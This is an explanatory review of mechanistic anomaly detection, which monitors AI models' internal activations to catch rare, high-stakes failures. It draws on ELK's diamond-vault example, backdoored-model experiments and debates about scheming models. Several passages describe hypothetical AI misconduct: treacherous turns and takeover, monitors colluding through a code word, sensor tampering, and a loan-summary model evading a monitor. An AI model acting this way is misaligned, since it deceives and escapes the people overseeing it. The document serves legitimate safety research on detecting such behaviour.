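# Detecting High-Stakes Failures of AI Systems with Anomaly Detectors on Internal Computation

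## What does it mean to watch a model's internal computation for anomalies?

An anomaly detector on internal computation monitors the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. It compares them with the numbers the same network computed on cases that people have reason to trust, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. This is useful because an output can be a poor guide to what produced it. People can often check whether a model's answer is right, but *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) points out that this check doesn't show whether normal or abnormal processing led to the answer. For example, an image classifier may output "airplane" because the picture contains an airplane, or because somebody trained it to do so whenever a checkerboard pattern appears. In the second case, the model has a backdoor,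 which is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger is present.

Researchers call the ambitious version of this idea mechanistic anomaly detection. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as flagging when a model acts for abnormal reasons, even when nobody has a satisfactory description of the model's parts. It also doesn't require anyone to specify the failure beforehand. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment theory group, asked whether one could detect bad behaviour "without having to know exactly what it looks like".

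### From activations to an alarm

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list and passes that on. These intermediate numbers are called activations. In some of the language models studied in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026), a single layer has about 4,096 activations, few of which have an obvious meaning on their own.

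A detector identifies unusual activations by comparing them with ordinary ones. The ordinary ones come from the trusted set, a collection of cases in which the model is known to have behaved well. "Known" can mean that somebody checked each case, that the cases are so easy that the model's behaviour on them is hardly in doubt, or only that the developers assume it behaved well.

An experiment in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) shows how the parts fit together. The researchers trained two open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set held only Alice-like prompts with questions from the easiest quarter. The researchers recorded each model's activations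 on those prompts and fitted a statistical description to them. They then gave the model questions from the hardest quarter, with new names of both kinds, and measured how poorly the new activations fitted the description.

That measurement is the anomaly score, a single number for each input, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. One simple score is the distance between the new activations and the average of the trusted ones, but there are many others. The detector raises an alarm when s(x) > τ, where s(x) is the score of input x and τ is a threshold that someone has to choose. A lower threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms.

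Some invented figures make the trade-off concrete. Suppose a detector scores 10,000 cases, of which 100 are failures:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal cases | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All cases | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 cases, 100 of which are failures. The base rate, the share of all cases that are failures, is 1%. The detector raises an alarm on 80 of the 100 failures, so its catch rate, the share of failures it flags, is 80%. It also raises an alarm on 198 of the 9,900 normal cases, so its false-alarm rate, the share of normal cases it flags, is 2%. Even with this low false-alarm rate, only 80 of the 278 alarms (about 29%) point to a real failure, because normal cases outnumber failures by 99 to 1.

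Changing a detector's threshold changes both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate, which makes detectors hard to compare. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots catch rate against false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. For example, if two failures score 9 and 4, and three normal cases score 1, 3 and 5, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the 4 loses to the 5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is the same whether failures make up a tenth of the cases or a millionth.

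### The diamond in the vault

The standard example of why to look past a model's output comes from ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with so many sensors and actuators that no human could operate them all, so an AI system does. The system contains a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many such sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would judge best.

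Footage can show what looks like a diamond on its pedestal even if someone has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. The predicted images can be identical in every pixel, so studying them more closely doesn't help. More cameras would help, especially cameras that watch each other, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them. But they decline to rely on this, because sufficiently complicated plans might defeat any set of sensors, and they think it would be dangerous if people had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

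The predictor correctly predicted what the tampered camera would show, so its computation must have taken the tampering into account. It therefore contains information about the tampering that doesn't appear in the picture. The 2021 report looked for ways to train a model to answer questions about such things honestly. But an add-on that reports what a human would believe after watching the video fits the training examples just as well as one that reports what happened.

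In 2022 Paul Christiano described a different approach, developed with Xu, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge). One collects cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there and, without questioning the model, looks for the explanation of why it predicts a steady diamond in those cases. The explanation might be roughly that cameras pick up light reflected from an arrangement of atoms, and that the arrangement is stable. When the model predicts a diamond again on a new input, one checks whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction.

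Now suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same because the robber deliberately built an object that reflects light as the diamond did, not because the diamond's atoms are stable, so the usual explanation fails. Christiano argues that it would fail even for a replica exact to the last atom, because atoms normally stay put by withstanding small disturbances, whereas here someone engineered an enormous disturbance to leave the arrangement unchanged.

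The general problem statement drops the diamond. There is a function f, which combines an AI model with some property of its output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. There is a training set D, on which f(x) varies around its mean, E[f]. Then comes a new input, x\*. The question is how much of the deviation

f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

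For example, suppose f averages 0.70 on D and varies there with ordinary factors, such as whether the door is locked. On the new input, f is 0.95, a deviation of 0.25. If the ordinary factors account for the whole deviation, the model is predicting a safe diamond for the usual reasons. If they account for only 0.05, and the other 0.20 comes from a part of the computation that never made a difference to f on D, the model is predicting a safe diamond for a novel reason. Someone who sees only the 0.95 can't tell which case it is.

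A real model would have many reasons for one prediction, and the training set may not be perfectly clean. Christiano sketches a deliberately pessimistic way to handle this. Suppose careful preparation ensures that bad reasons, including tampering, account for at most a small fraction ε of the safe-looking cases in D. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the effect could then be the complete set of good ones. The detector treats a new prediction as suspect if even one such set fails to explain it. It therefore also flags predictions made for a good reason that is rarer than ε, because the data can't be used to distinguish that reason from tampering.

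This account lacks an adequate definition of "explain". The Alignment Research Center post acknowledges this and is largely a case for looking for one. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner et al., 2024) likewise reports that no formal definition of an anomalous mechanism is generally accepted, and calls finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. Experimenters have mostly used stand-ins, most commonly the statistical distance between activations. They also favour backdoored models as test subjects because, as Christiano notes, whoever inserted the backdoor can tell which of the two mechanisms is at work and can therefore check whether the detector is right.

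### Unusual inputs, unusual outputs, unusual reasons

A monitor might pick up three things that are easily confused: an unusual input, an unusual output, and an unusual reason for the output. In the vault, the first night that red emergency lamps light the room is an unusual input, but the predictor may handle it exactly as it handles white light. Footage of an empty pedestal is an unusual output, but the predictor's usual workings will produce it if a thief really is going to get through. The robber with the fake causes the predictor to produce its output for an unusual reason, even though the input and output may both look ordinary. The Alignment Research Center post states explicitly that a model may process a strange input normally and an innocuous one abnormally.

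The same post lists cases from ordinary language models. In one, a model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model could write the same text either because it lacks the right answer or because it has the answer but infers that the character would not.

A monitor that reads activations may still detect unusual inputs rather than unusual reasons for the model's behavior, because activations carry a great deal of information about the input. For example, the detector that Chen and colleagues built uses only activations, but its stated purpose is to flag inputs unlike the safe data they fitted it on, and its scores measure how much an input differs from that data.

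Johnston and colleagues found the same confusion in their own test. In the earlier version of the datasets, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every faulty one the name "Bob", so a detector could do well by detecting that "Alice" was missing, without responding to the faulty reasoning. They then introduced the 32 names and made sure that no name in the trusted set appeared in the test. After this change, a distance-based detector on the Mistral model did the same or worse on every task but one, and much worse on many of them, so some of the earlier success had evidently come from the name.

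Even after this correction, the results show that activations can separate two modes of working when the outputs match, at least in models trained to have exactly two modes and to switch between them on a cue in the prompt. On many questions the faulty rule happens to give the same answer as correct reasoning. These questions are small-scale versions of the diamond problem, because two different processes can produce the same output. On them, the best method for the Mistral model reached an average AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.964 on questions where the answers differed. That method had access to the unlabelled test cases as well as the trusted ones, which helps. For Llama, the same method scored 0.806 where the answers matched and 0.766 where they differed.

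An unusual reason is not necessarily a bad one either. In Christiano's vault example, the diamond may appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because the AI system stopped an attempted theft, or because somebody tampered with the sensors. If the training cases contain no attempted robberies, a clever defence is as unusual as tampering and may set off the same alarm. The alarm is then a reason to investigate, which is fine if somebody is able to do so and there are not too many alarms.

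### Anomaly detectors and probes

Reports of "monitoring a model's internals" often refer to probes, which read the same activations as anomaly detectors but need different training data. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a particular thing in a model's activations, using labelled examples with and without it. A probe for deception needs activations from both deceptive and honest cases, whereas an anomaly detector is trained only on the honest ones. Jenner and colleagues treat the missing labels as central to the difficulty, because with labels for the anomalies, detecting them would be ordinary supervised learning.

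Monitors trained with labeled unsafe examples are more accurate than monitors fitted on safe data alone. Chen and colleagues tested both kinds on the same models. On Llama 3 8B, a linear probe trained with unsafe examples reached an AUROC of 0.972, and the better of their two safe-data detectors reached 0.937. The gap was far wider on the much smaller Qwen2 1.5B, where the probe reached 0.982 and the detector 0.794.

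Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes can find only concepts that people have defined precisely enough to build good data for. They add that probes detect correlations, so a probe may respond to something that merely accompanied the concept in the training examples. New attacks on language models appear all the time, and a probe trained on last year's attacks isn't guaranteed to detect this year's. An anomaly detector doesn't need labeled examples of each kind of failure, but it does depend on the trusted set. If that set is too narrow, the detector flags harmless inputs because they are unfamiliar. If the set contains a failure that nobody noticed, the detector may learn to treat similar failures as normal.

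*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a detector calibrated on 200 clean cases with a method that also uses labelled examples of each attack. The labelled method's lead was largest on harmful requests in plain wording, which suggests that missing labels hurt most when nothing about the input looks odd. Its lead was smallest on requests wrapped in a well-known template for getting round a model's restrictions, where the template itself is unusual. We would expect both results if the unlabelled detector relies heavily on inputs being unusual.

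The border between the two is not perfectly sharp. Chen and colleagues also gave their methods a small calibration sample, 1% of which came from outside the safe data, and report near-optimal results. By the definitions here, a method given such a sample is no longer a pure anomaly detector, and its score is not evidence of how well it would have done without the sample.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes failures

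Missing labels matter less when people can safely wait to collect some. Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes "if we care very little about any small number of decisions". The system then only has to behave well on average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano says this requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or to seize control of resources from humans. Under those conditions, a system may behave badly for a while when its circumstances change, but people can keep retraining it until it adapts and lose little in the meantime.

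There is a formal version. An AI system makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the largest difference that any single decision can make to the total value of the outcome, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can be retrained on what has just happened. The low-stakes goal is for the system to end up within O(ρk√T) of a perfectly well-behaved one, meaning that the shortfall grows no faster than a constant times ρk√T. Take ρ as one dollar and k as 100, and ignore the constant. After a million decisions the shortfall is at most $100,000, or ten cents per decision. After a hundred million it is one cent per decision. The product ρk stands for the damage the system can do before retraining catches up with it, and the goal means something only if that is small beside everything at stake. (Christiano notes that the standard proof of such a bound covers only convex problems,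 which the training of neural networks is not. He expects something similar to hold anyway, on heuristic grounds.)

The faulty answers in the experiment by Johnston and colleagues are low-stakes failures. If a model gets a sum wrong because it followed a bad rule, someone can correct the answer and add the case to the training data. A detector that flagged one such error in ten would still be worth having, since each error it catches helps prevent later ones. Low-stakes failures can still be dangerous, however. Christiano describes a world that gets worse through many small steps, none of them decisive or intelligible to the people watching.

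A high-stakes failure is one so harmful that a single occurrence is unacceptable and nobody can correct it afterwards. The usual example is a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well throughout training because doing so serves its goals for now, then tries to take control once it can succeed. In this case ρ is as large as everything there is to lose, so the bound guarantees nothing. Jenner and colleagues describe such failures as very rare during training, so there may well be no genuine example to train a probe on. This is the main reason for wanting a detector that doesn't need examples of failure.

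Two experimental set-ups correspond loosely to the two kinds of stakes. In the offline setting, the detector's builders have both the trusted cases and the unlabelled cases they want to judge. In the online setting, they have only the trusted cases until the system is in use. Johnston and colleagues liken the first to gradually improving at catching a recurring problem, and the second to having to catch a problem the first time it arises. The comparison applies only to what information is available, since the failures in their online tests were the same wrong answers as in the offline ones.

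Detecting a failure is also not always enough. Christiano hopes that if a model attempts a treacherous turn, the alarm will give people the chance to shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. He acknowledges that this may be inadequate in some high-stakes situations, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or because nobody can judge the flagged case even after examining it.

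## Why are rare, high-consequence failures the hardest to catch?

A failure that is both rare and irreversible creates five difficulties for a detector, some much better supported by evidence than others. Several would remain even if the detector were very accurate by ordinary standards.

### There is no second chance

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 small errors a day and a detector catches 70% of them. Staff correct the flagged errors and retrain the system on them once a week. If each retraining removes 70% of the remaining errors, the daily number falls from 1,000 to 300, then 90, then 27, and the system makes about 10,000 errors in all. Without the detector, it would make 365,000 in the first year. This is optimistic, because the detector may miss kinds of errors that retraining on the flagged ones doesn't fix. But even if the number stays at 300 a day after the first retraining, the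 first year's total is about 114,000, less than a third of the total without the detector.

Now suppose a system attempts one irreversible act a year, and the detector again has a 70% chance of catching it. Even in the best case, where one caught attempt shows the developers how to prevent all later ones, the chance of disaster is 30%, because the detector may miss the first attempt. If the developers learn nothing from a caught attempt, the chance of at least one miss in five years is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Reducing the risk to 1% in the best case requires a detector that catches 99% of first attempts.

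Christiano bounds the losses from small errors, but there is no similar bound for irreversible acts. In *low stakes alignment*, he writes that we "don't know quite how to formulate catastrophes".

Johnston and colleagues use the offline and online settings as rough stand-ins for low and high stakes, and the two settings partly reproduce the difference between recurring errors and a single irreversible act. Their best offline method looks for directions in which the unlabelled activations vary more than the trusted ones, since a large group of similar failures would produce such a direction. It reached an average AUROC of 0.936 on the Mistral model, against 0.852 for the best online method. On Llama the gap was smaller (0.791 against 0.762), and two other offline methods did worse on Mistral than the best online one.

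So detectors did only modestly worse online than offline. This gap probably understates how hard rare failures are to catch, because failures were common in the test data and the online setting only removes the detector's access to them. The offline advantage would largely disappear if failures were rare. Keenan and colleagues, who also found that offline detection worked better, think this is partly because many anomalies shared a mechanism and so formed a recognisable cluster, which one attempt a year would not do.

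Keenan and colleagues also tested what happens when a model has seen few training examples of the bad behaviour. They varied the share of training images that carried the trigger in image classifiers with backdoors. On their measure, which runs from 0 to 1, a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that blocks a fully reliable attack without harming normal use scores 1. Their best online method averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training images carried the trigger, but 0.63 when 0.1% did. Some of that fall may have occurred because the model had barely learned the backdoor. Such a backdoor may work only some of the time, and the measure can't reach 1 if there were few successful attacks to block. About half of the test images carried the trigger in every case, so the result concerns rarity in training.

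### Nobody has enough confirmed examples

An anomaly detector can be trained without examples of failure, but its builders need such examples to choose between detectors and to test whether the chosen one works. In the experiments by Johnston and colleagues, the AUROCs for detecting faulty answers about the sentiment of a text averaged 0.488 on Mistral, which is no better than guessing, and the best was 0.760. The researchers could tell which was best because they knew which answers came from the faulty rule. Someone guarding against a failure that has never happened would not have that information. Similarly, Keenan and colleagues gave each detector in their image tests the threshold at which it did best against the attacks. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it can't be done before an attack has happened.

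Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that deliberately producing examples of strategic deception is harder than it looks. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it is aimed at what the opponent will come to believe, while an opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct. A model's deceptive output could be either kind, and the text often isn't enough to tell which.

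Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model ended up describing disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned the concealment or simply acquired a habit of writing critically about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, given how narrow the training was, but say that confirming this would take further investigation. They raise a similar doubt about models told to act out a deceptive character, which may only be following instructions.

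Keenan and colleagues use backdoored models because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason deceptively on their own. But Smith and colleagues ask whether a model that misbehaves when it sees a trigger phrase is deceiving anyone or merely executing a conditioned reflex. If it is a reflex, detecting it is weak evidence that the same detector would catch a model that plans its deception.

This argument applies to deception more than to high-stakes failures in general. If a system deletes a company's only backup, anyone can label the outcome without knowing what the system was trying to do. But a detector of unusual reasons also needs a label for the reason, and an accidental deletion may look very different inside the model from sabotage.

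### The dangerous circumstances may not come up in testing

Even a long series of tests with no failures can provide little evidence about rare events. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Even if the test queries are a perfect sample of what users will ask, a failure that occurs once in a million queries has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, yet it would happen about 1,000 times a day at a billion daily queries.

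Jones and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. They estimate the probability p that a query produces the bad behaviour on any one attempt, rather than only recording whether it did. This probability is often small but not zero, even for queries that the model nearly always refuses. They then measure how p grows among the worst queries as the sample gets larger, and extrapolate to samples larger than they can test.

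To illustrate the extrapolation, suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 1/10,000 and the worst in 1,000 has p = 1/1,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3, so it is multiplied by 0.75. The method assumes that the same factor applies to every further tenfold increase in the number of queries, so −log₁₀ p should be 2.25 for the worst query in 10,000 (p of about 0.6%) and about 1.69 for the worst in 100,000 (p of about 2%). In practice, the method fits a line to the ten worst queries instead of relying on two points. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions came within a factor of ten of the true value.

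This method works well for failures that are rare by chance, but its forecasts span only up to three orders of magnitude. A failure that occurs once a year in a system handling a billion queries a day has a rate of one in 365 billion, which is more than eight orders of magnitude beyond a test of 1,000 queries. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones and that the bad behaviour already has some small probability of appearing among them.

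A model that conceals its aims would break that assumption. In his interview with Xu, Filan imagines an AI system that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. If its developers train and test it only up to day 40, it passes every test, even if they repeat the tests a million times. Testing would also miss a plan that depends on some other sign that the system is no longer in a test. An anomaly detector might help if the plan, or the moment of acting on it, looked unusual inside the model, but that is a further assumption.

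### The trusted set may include the failure

Xu explains how anomaly detection might stop a very rare betrayal by assuming a clean set in which the AI system never does anything bad, and he acknowledges that this assumption could be disputed.

Keenan and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. Their detector makes many small random changes to a model's parameters and checks whether its error on a new input rises and falls together with its error on the trusted inputs. They slipped images with the backdoor trigger into the trusted set of an image classifier and measured how well two versions of the detector still recognised other images with that trigger:

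| Share of trusted images with the trigger | AUROC, averaging over all trusted images | AUROC, comparing class by class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 |

Keenan and colleagues call this graceful degradation, which is fair for the first column. The second looks worse if one counts mistakes, because the share of pairs in which a clean image scores as more suspicious than a backdoored one rises about fortyfold, from 0.3% to 12.2%. Including images with a different trigger in the trusted set had almost no effect, so a trusted set can contain some bad behaviour and still help detect bad behaviour of another kind.

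It isn't obvious which result applies to a catastrophe. A trusted set is unlikely to contain a catastrophe, because someone would have noticed. It might well contain smaller behaviours that lead up to one, such as a model checking whether anyone is watching, or making a minor unauthorised change that no reviewer caught. If the catastrophe used the same internal mechanisms as these precursors, the contamination would be the damaging kind. The experiment tested one attack on one small image model, so it can't show how much a real precursor's mechanisms would overlap with those of a real catastrophe.

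### The alarm has to come in time, and someone has to be able to respond

Discovering a small error an hour late is usually still useful, but an alarm about an irreversible act must come before the act takes effect, so the detector's speed matters as well as its accuracy. Keenan and colleagues' detector averaged about 12 seconds per case on a language model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds on one with 8 billion, across 939 cases on a single high-end processor. Simpler detectors that read activations took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model.

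A 26-second delay is a serious problem if the system acts before the verdict arrives, but not if it has to wait. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector to pick out candidates and sending only those to the slower one. This saves time but catches fewer failures, because a failure has to trigger both detectors. If each detector catches 90% of failures and their misses are independent, the pair catches 81%.

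Planning may give a detector extra time. Filan suggests to Xu that a system would have to plan a harmful act before carrying it out, so a detector could respond to the plan, and Xu agrees that this is one reason to look at internal reasoning. A plan that unfolds over weeks leaves time to investigate, but one that the model forms and executes within a single answer leaves almost none.

It is less clear what people should do after the detector raises an alarm, which Xu calls "a bit confusing". The usual proposal is to shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case, but Christiano concedes that there are exceptions. For example, it might be unsafe to switch off an AI system that balances an electricity grid, even briefly. He writes in the Alignment Research Center post that such situations would need some other mechanism. A better detector doesn't solve this, but preparation might,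 such as keeping a simpler system ready to take over.

### Flagging everything unfamiliar

Jenner argues that rare, high-stakes failures are in one respect easier to catch than they look, because anomaly detection can already be useful against them without generalizing from simple, well-understood cases to harder ones. If people can establish, with enough effort, that a case involved no tampering, they might build a trusted set of cases that covers nearly everything the system will ordinarily encounter. They could then reasonably flag anything outside that set. The detector would flag dangerous circumstances that never came up in testing simply because they are new.

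Xu describes a similar rule for failures that occur in familiar circumstances. Suppose an AI system betrays its users once in a billion cases, and its developers have a million cases in which it behaved well. They flag any new case in which the system works in a way not seen in those million. Xu estimates that about one case in a million would then be a false alarm, since any way of working much more common than that would already have appeared among the million.

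That estimate depends on how many rare but harmless ways of working there are. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the trusted ones, the chance that it is the first of its kind is about equal to the share of trusted cases that are the only one of their kind. One such case in a million gives Xu's figure, but 5,000 in a million would give a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, or five million alarms a day at a billion queries a day. Filan raises a related objection with the example of an AI journalist that has to report on a coup unlike anything in its training. Xu replies that the journalist may still be gathering and describing facts in its usual way, just as a model that has learned to add can add larger numbers than it has seen before. That keeps false alarms down only if the detector groups cases broadly, and a betrayal could more easily fall into a broader group.

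The experiments offer limited support for the idea that detection is easier under familiar conditions. Keenan and colleagues tested a model that does sums correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob". Their trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and they separated the Alice cases from the Bob cases perfectly. Johnston and colleagues required their detectors to generalize from easy questions to hard ones and got mixed results overall, but some of their detectors were also perfect on addition. The test by Keenan and colleagues was also offline and used only those two names, so part of its success may come from detecting that "Alice" was missing.

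A broad trusted set is also harder to keep free of failures. Checking a million cases at ten minutes each would take one person about 83 years of full-time work, so most of the checking would have to be automatic or superficial. A failure that occurs once in a million cases has a 63% chance of appearing in a set that large. If the checks miss it, a rule that flags only what is new will miss every later failure of that kind.

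## Would a catastrophic act look unusual inside the model?

An anomaly detector can stop a betrayal only if the betrayal looks different inside the model from the good behaviour that came before it. This is least certain for a scheming model, which waits for a chance to make a treacherous turn, because its reasoning when it betrays its users may closely resemble its reasoning before then.

### What makes the answers vary

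In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano argues for optimism using the example of a network that learns to predict videos but wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. During training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so it reports what it expects to see. Once people are using it, it deliberately gives wrong answers that help a robot rebellion, because that would lead to more paperclips. Christiano accepts that both behaviours involve the same parts of the network, but he hopes a detector could tell them apart by what makes the answers vary.

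A simplified formula shows the idea. Let b(x) be the network's honest belief about input x, let s(x) be the answer that would most help the rebellion, and let h be 1 if the network decides to be honest and 0 if it doesn't. Its output is then

f(x) = h·b(x) + (1 − h)·s(x).

Throughout training h is 1, so all the variation in f comes from b. Suppose the network assigns a 10% chance to a door in the video opening, but outputs 90% because the rebels need people to expect it to open. An explanation based on the training cases accounts for an output of 10%. The other 80 percentage points come from the change in h and from s, which never affected the output during training.

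Xu makes a similar argument about the system that Filan imagines taking over on day 50. Anyone who explains why that system behaved well in training has to mention that it checks the date and that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation no longer holds, so a detector could raise an alarm even if nobody knows what the system will do next. Xu would flag anything that stayed constant in training and then changed. He also points out that this could flag harmless models, because the calendar year may have been constant in training and it changes every January.

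### The usual-reason objection

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts that this approach works for schemers. He argues that a schemer betrays its users for the same reason it does everything else, which is to gain power in the long run. Cooperating used to serve that goal best, and now rebelling does. If "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough to include this, the betrayal counts as normal, but a much narrower definition will make the detector raise alarms about many harmless new situations. Filan raises a similar objection with Xu, that at a high enough level of description the system was always just waiting until it could take over.

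The objection is stronger for a model that re-estimates its chance of success each time than for one that checks the date. Suppose a model values a successful takeover twice as much as it fears a failed one, so it rebels if it puts its chance of success above one in three. In training, its estimate moves between 0 and 5%, and it cooperates. Later, the estimate reaches 60%, and it rebels. The model used the same rule throughout, and its estimate already varied during training, so a detector can't simply look for a change in something that was constant in training.

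Jenner raises the same difficulty and answers that "It was pursuing its goals" is an incomplete explanation, because it leaves out why the model thought this particular output would serve those goals. He hopes that any adequate explanation would have to include whether the model believed it could take over now. In the invented example, it would include the 60% and the fact that the comparison favoured rebellion for the first time.

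Jenner's other example is easier for a detector. Several AI systems monitor each other, and all of them would secretly like to carry out a coup. People train the monitors to report simulated coups, so the monitors normally report whatever they see. But the systems might recognise a real coup by a code word that only an AI would know. When a monitor reports that all is well on an ordinary day, the explanation is that it found nothing wrong. During a real coup, the explanation for the same report has to include the code word, which played no part in the trusted cases.

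Matolcsi's second objection is that a scheming model may already have made small, unnoticed subversive moves in training. Suppose the model in the invented example sometimes skipped a tedious safety check because it was 90% sure of getting away with it. Its comparison would already have favoured disobedience many times, so only the size of the prize would be new in a catastrophic act. This is the problem of the contaminated trusted set again, and the experiment by Keenan and colleagues suggests that examples of the same mechanism do the most damage. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to build a training set that is both diverse enough to be useful and free of such moves. Jenner also finds it scary to rely on a trusted set in which the AI systems are already scheming, though he would accept this as the only defence if people were highly confident in the detection method.

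A betrayal must involve some difference inside the model because, chance aside, a computation can't produce a different decision unless some quantity in it has changed. But the same is true of any two different answers, including two correct ones. Christiano and Jenner therefore give good reason to think that some description of the model makes the betrayal stand out. They don't show that a detector could find that description without being told what to look for, or that ordinary work wouldn't stand out just as much. Matolcsi shows that a broad description hides the betrayal, but he doesn't show that every narrower one causes too many false alarms. He allows that a suitable dividing line may exist and says he never understood why ARC believes one must exist.

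No experiment described so far settles whether a catastrophic act would look unusual inside the model. Johnston and colleagues got mixed results even on models with two separate ways of answering, and a schemer with one aim and one decision rule might be harder to catch. Two mechanisms can also differ without there being a computationally practical way to tell them apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines this problem.

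### Harmless novelty

A detector sensitive enough to flag a scheming model's change of plan may also flag good behaviour that is merely new, such as the clever defence in Christiano's vault example. Christiano describes this danger as anomaly detection that works "too well".

Matolcsi gives a more extreme case, in which a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. No training example contained nanobots. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi doubts that any definition would count this as the usual reason for a safe diamond and still count camera tampering as unusual. He expected false alarms whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while his colleagues at ARC expected them only in more outlandish situations. He isn't sure this was a real disagreement, because nobody had an algorithm to disagree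 about.

Filan asks Xu about a case in which the devil appears and the system can protect the diamond only by beating him at chess. Xu concedes that if the system had always protected the diamond by building walls, playing chess is probably a different mechanism. He also offers a case in which the harmless response and the catastrophic one share a cause. A meteor is heading for Earth, and people want the system to do something unprecedented to deflect it. A hostile system might instead use the distraction to rebel. A detector that flags anything new would raise an alarm in both cases.

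Christiano thinks the approach could be valuable anyway, because a system restricted to familiar ways of achieving its goals could still outperform people. When the worry is betrayal, it may also be acceptable to have people check every unfamiliar situation. That doesn't work in the meteor case, because waiting until somebody understands the plan could itself be catastrophic.

### Two sensors and a common cause

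Christiano proposes checking only whether the sensors report the diamond for the usual reason, not whether the diamond is safe for the usual reason. The system may then protect the diamond by any means, such as walls or nanobots, as long as the sensors report a diamond because one is there.

Xu explains how two sensors might make that distinction. A camera shows whether something looks like a diamond, and a scale shows whether it weighs as much as one. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the training cases, so each sensor reports a diamond about 50% of the time. If the reports were independent, both sensors would report a diamond in about 25% of cases, but they do so in about 50% because the diamond causes both reports. Suppose also that each sensor gives a false report in about one in 1,000 cases, independently of the other, so both do so together in about one in a million. An explanation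 that must cover 99.9% of what the model does in training therefore has to include the diamond but can leave out the simultaneous false reports.

For a new case, the detector searches for a set of mechanisms that still covers 99.9% of the training behaviour and explains each sensor's report separately, but doesn't explain why both sensors report a diamond at once. If such a set exists, it flags the case as suspicious.

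Xu illustrates this with an example in which a robber is on the way and there are five levers, each of which costs a dollar to flip. The first three together build a wall, the fourth turns on the camera's report, and the fifth turns on the scale's report.

| Levers | Cost | Why the camera reports a diamond | Why the scale reports a diamond | Can the explanation leave out the joint report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
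| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | The wall kept the diamond there | The wall kept the diamond there | No |
| 4 and 5 | $2 | Lever 4 | Lever 5 | Yes |

A system that looks for the easiest plan would flip levers 4 and 5. The detector rejects that plan because explaining the training cases doesn't require including two simultaneous manipulations. It accepts the plan to build a wall, even though the system has never built one before. Explaining either sensor's report requires including the wall and the diamond it protected, and the training cases already require the link from the diamond to both sensors.

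Filan objects that tampering may also have a common cause. If a very capable system wants both sensors to report a diamond, that desire explains both reports. Xu answers that the explanation has to be more detailed, because wanting something doesn't make it happen, and the chosen action still has to manipulate each sensor. He admits this part is confusing. His answer fits the levers well, but it fits much less well when a single act alters both sensors, such as replacing the software that collects their readings.

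Matolcsi discusses a version of the idea that relies on tampering being fragile. If someone deletes half of an honest system's actions, the robber may get the diamond, but the sensors will still agree with each other. If the system is tampering, the same deletion may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. So one could run the predictor on different subsets of a plan's actions and look for sensors that disagree.

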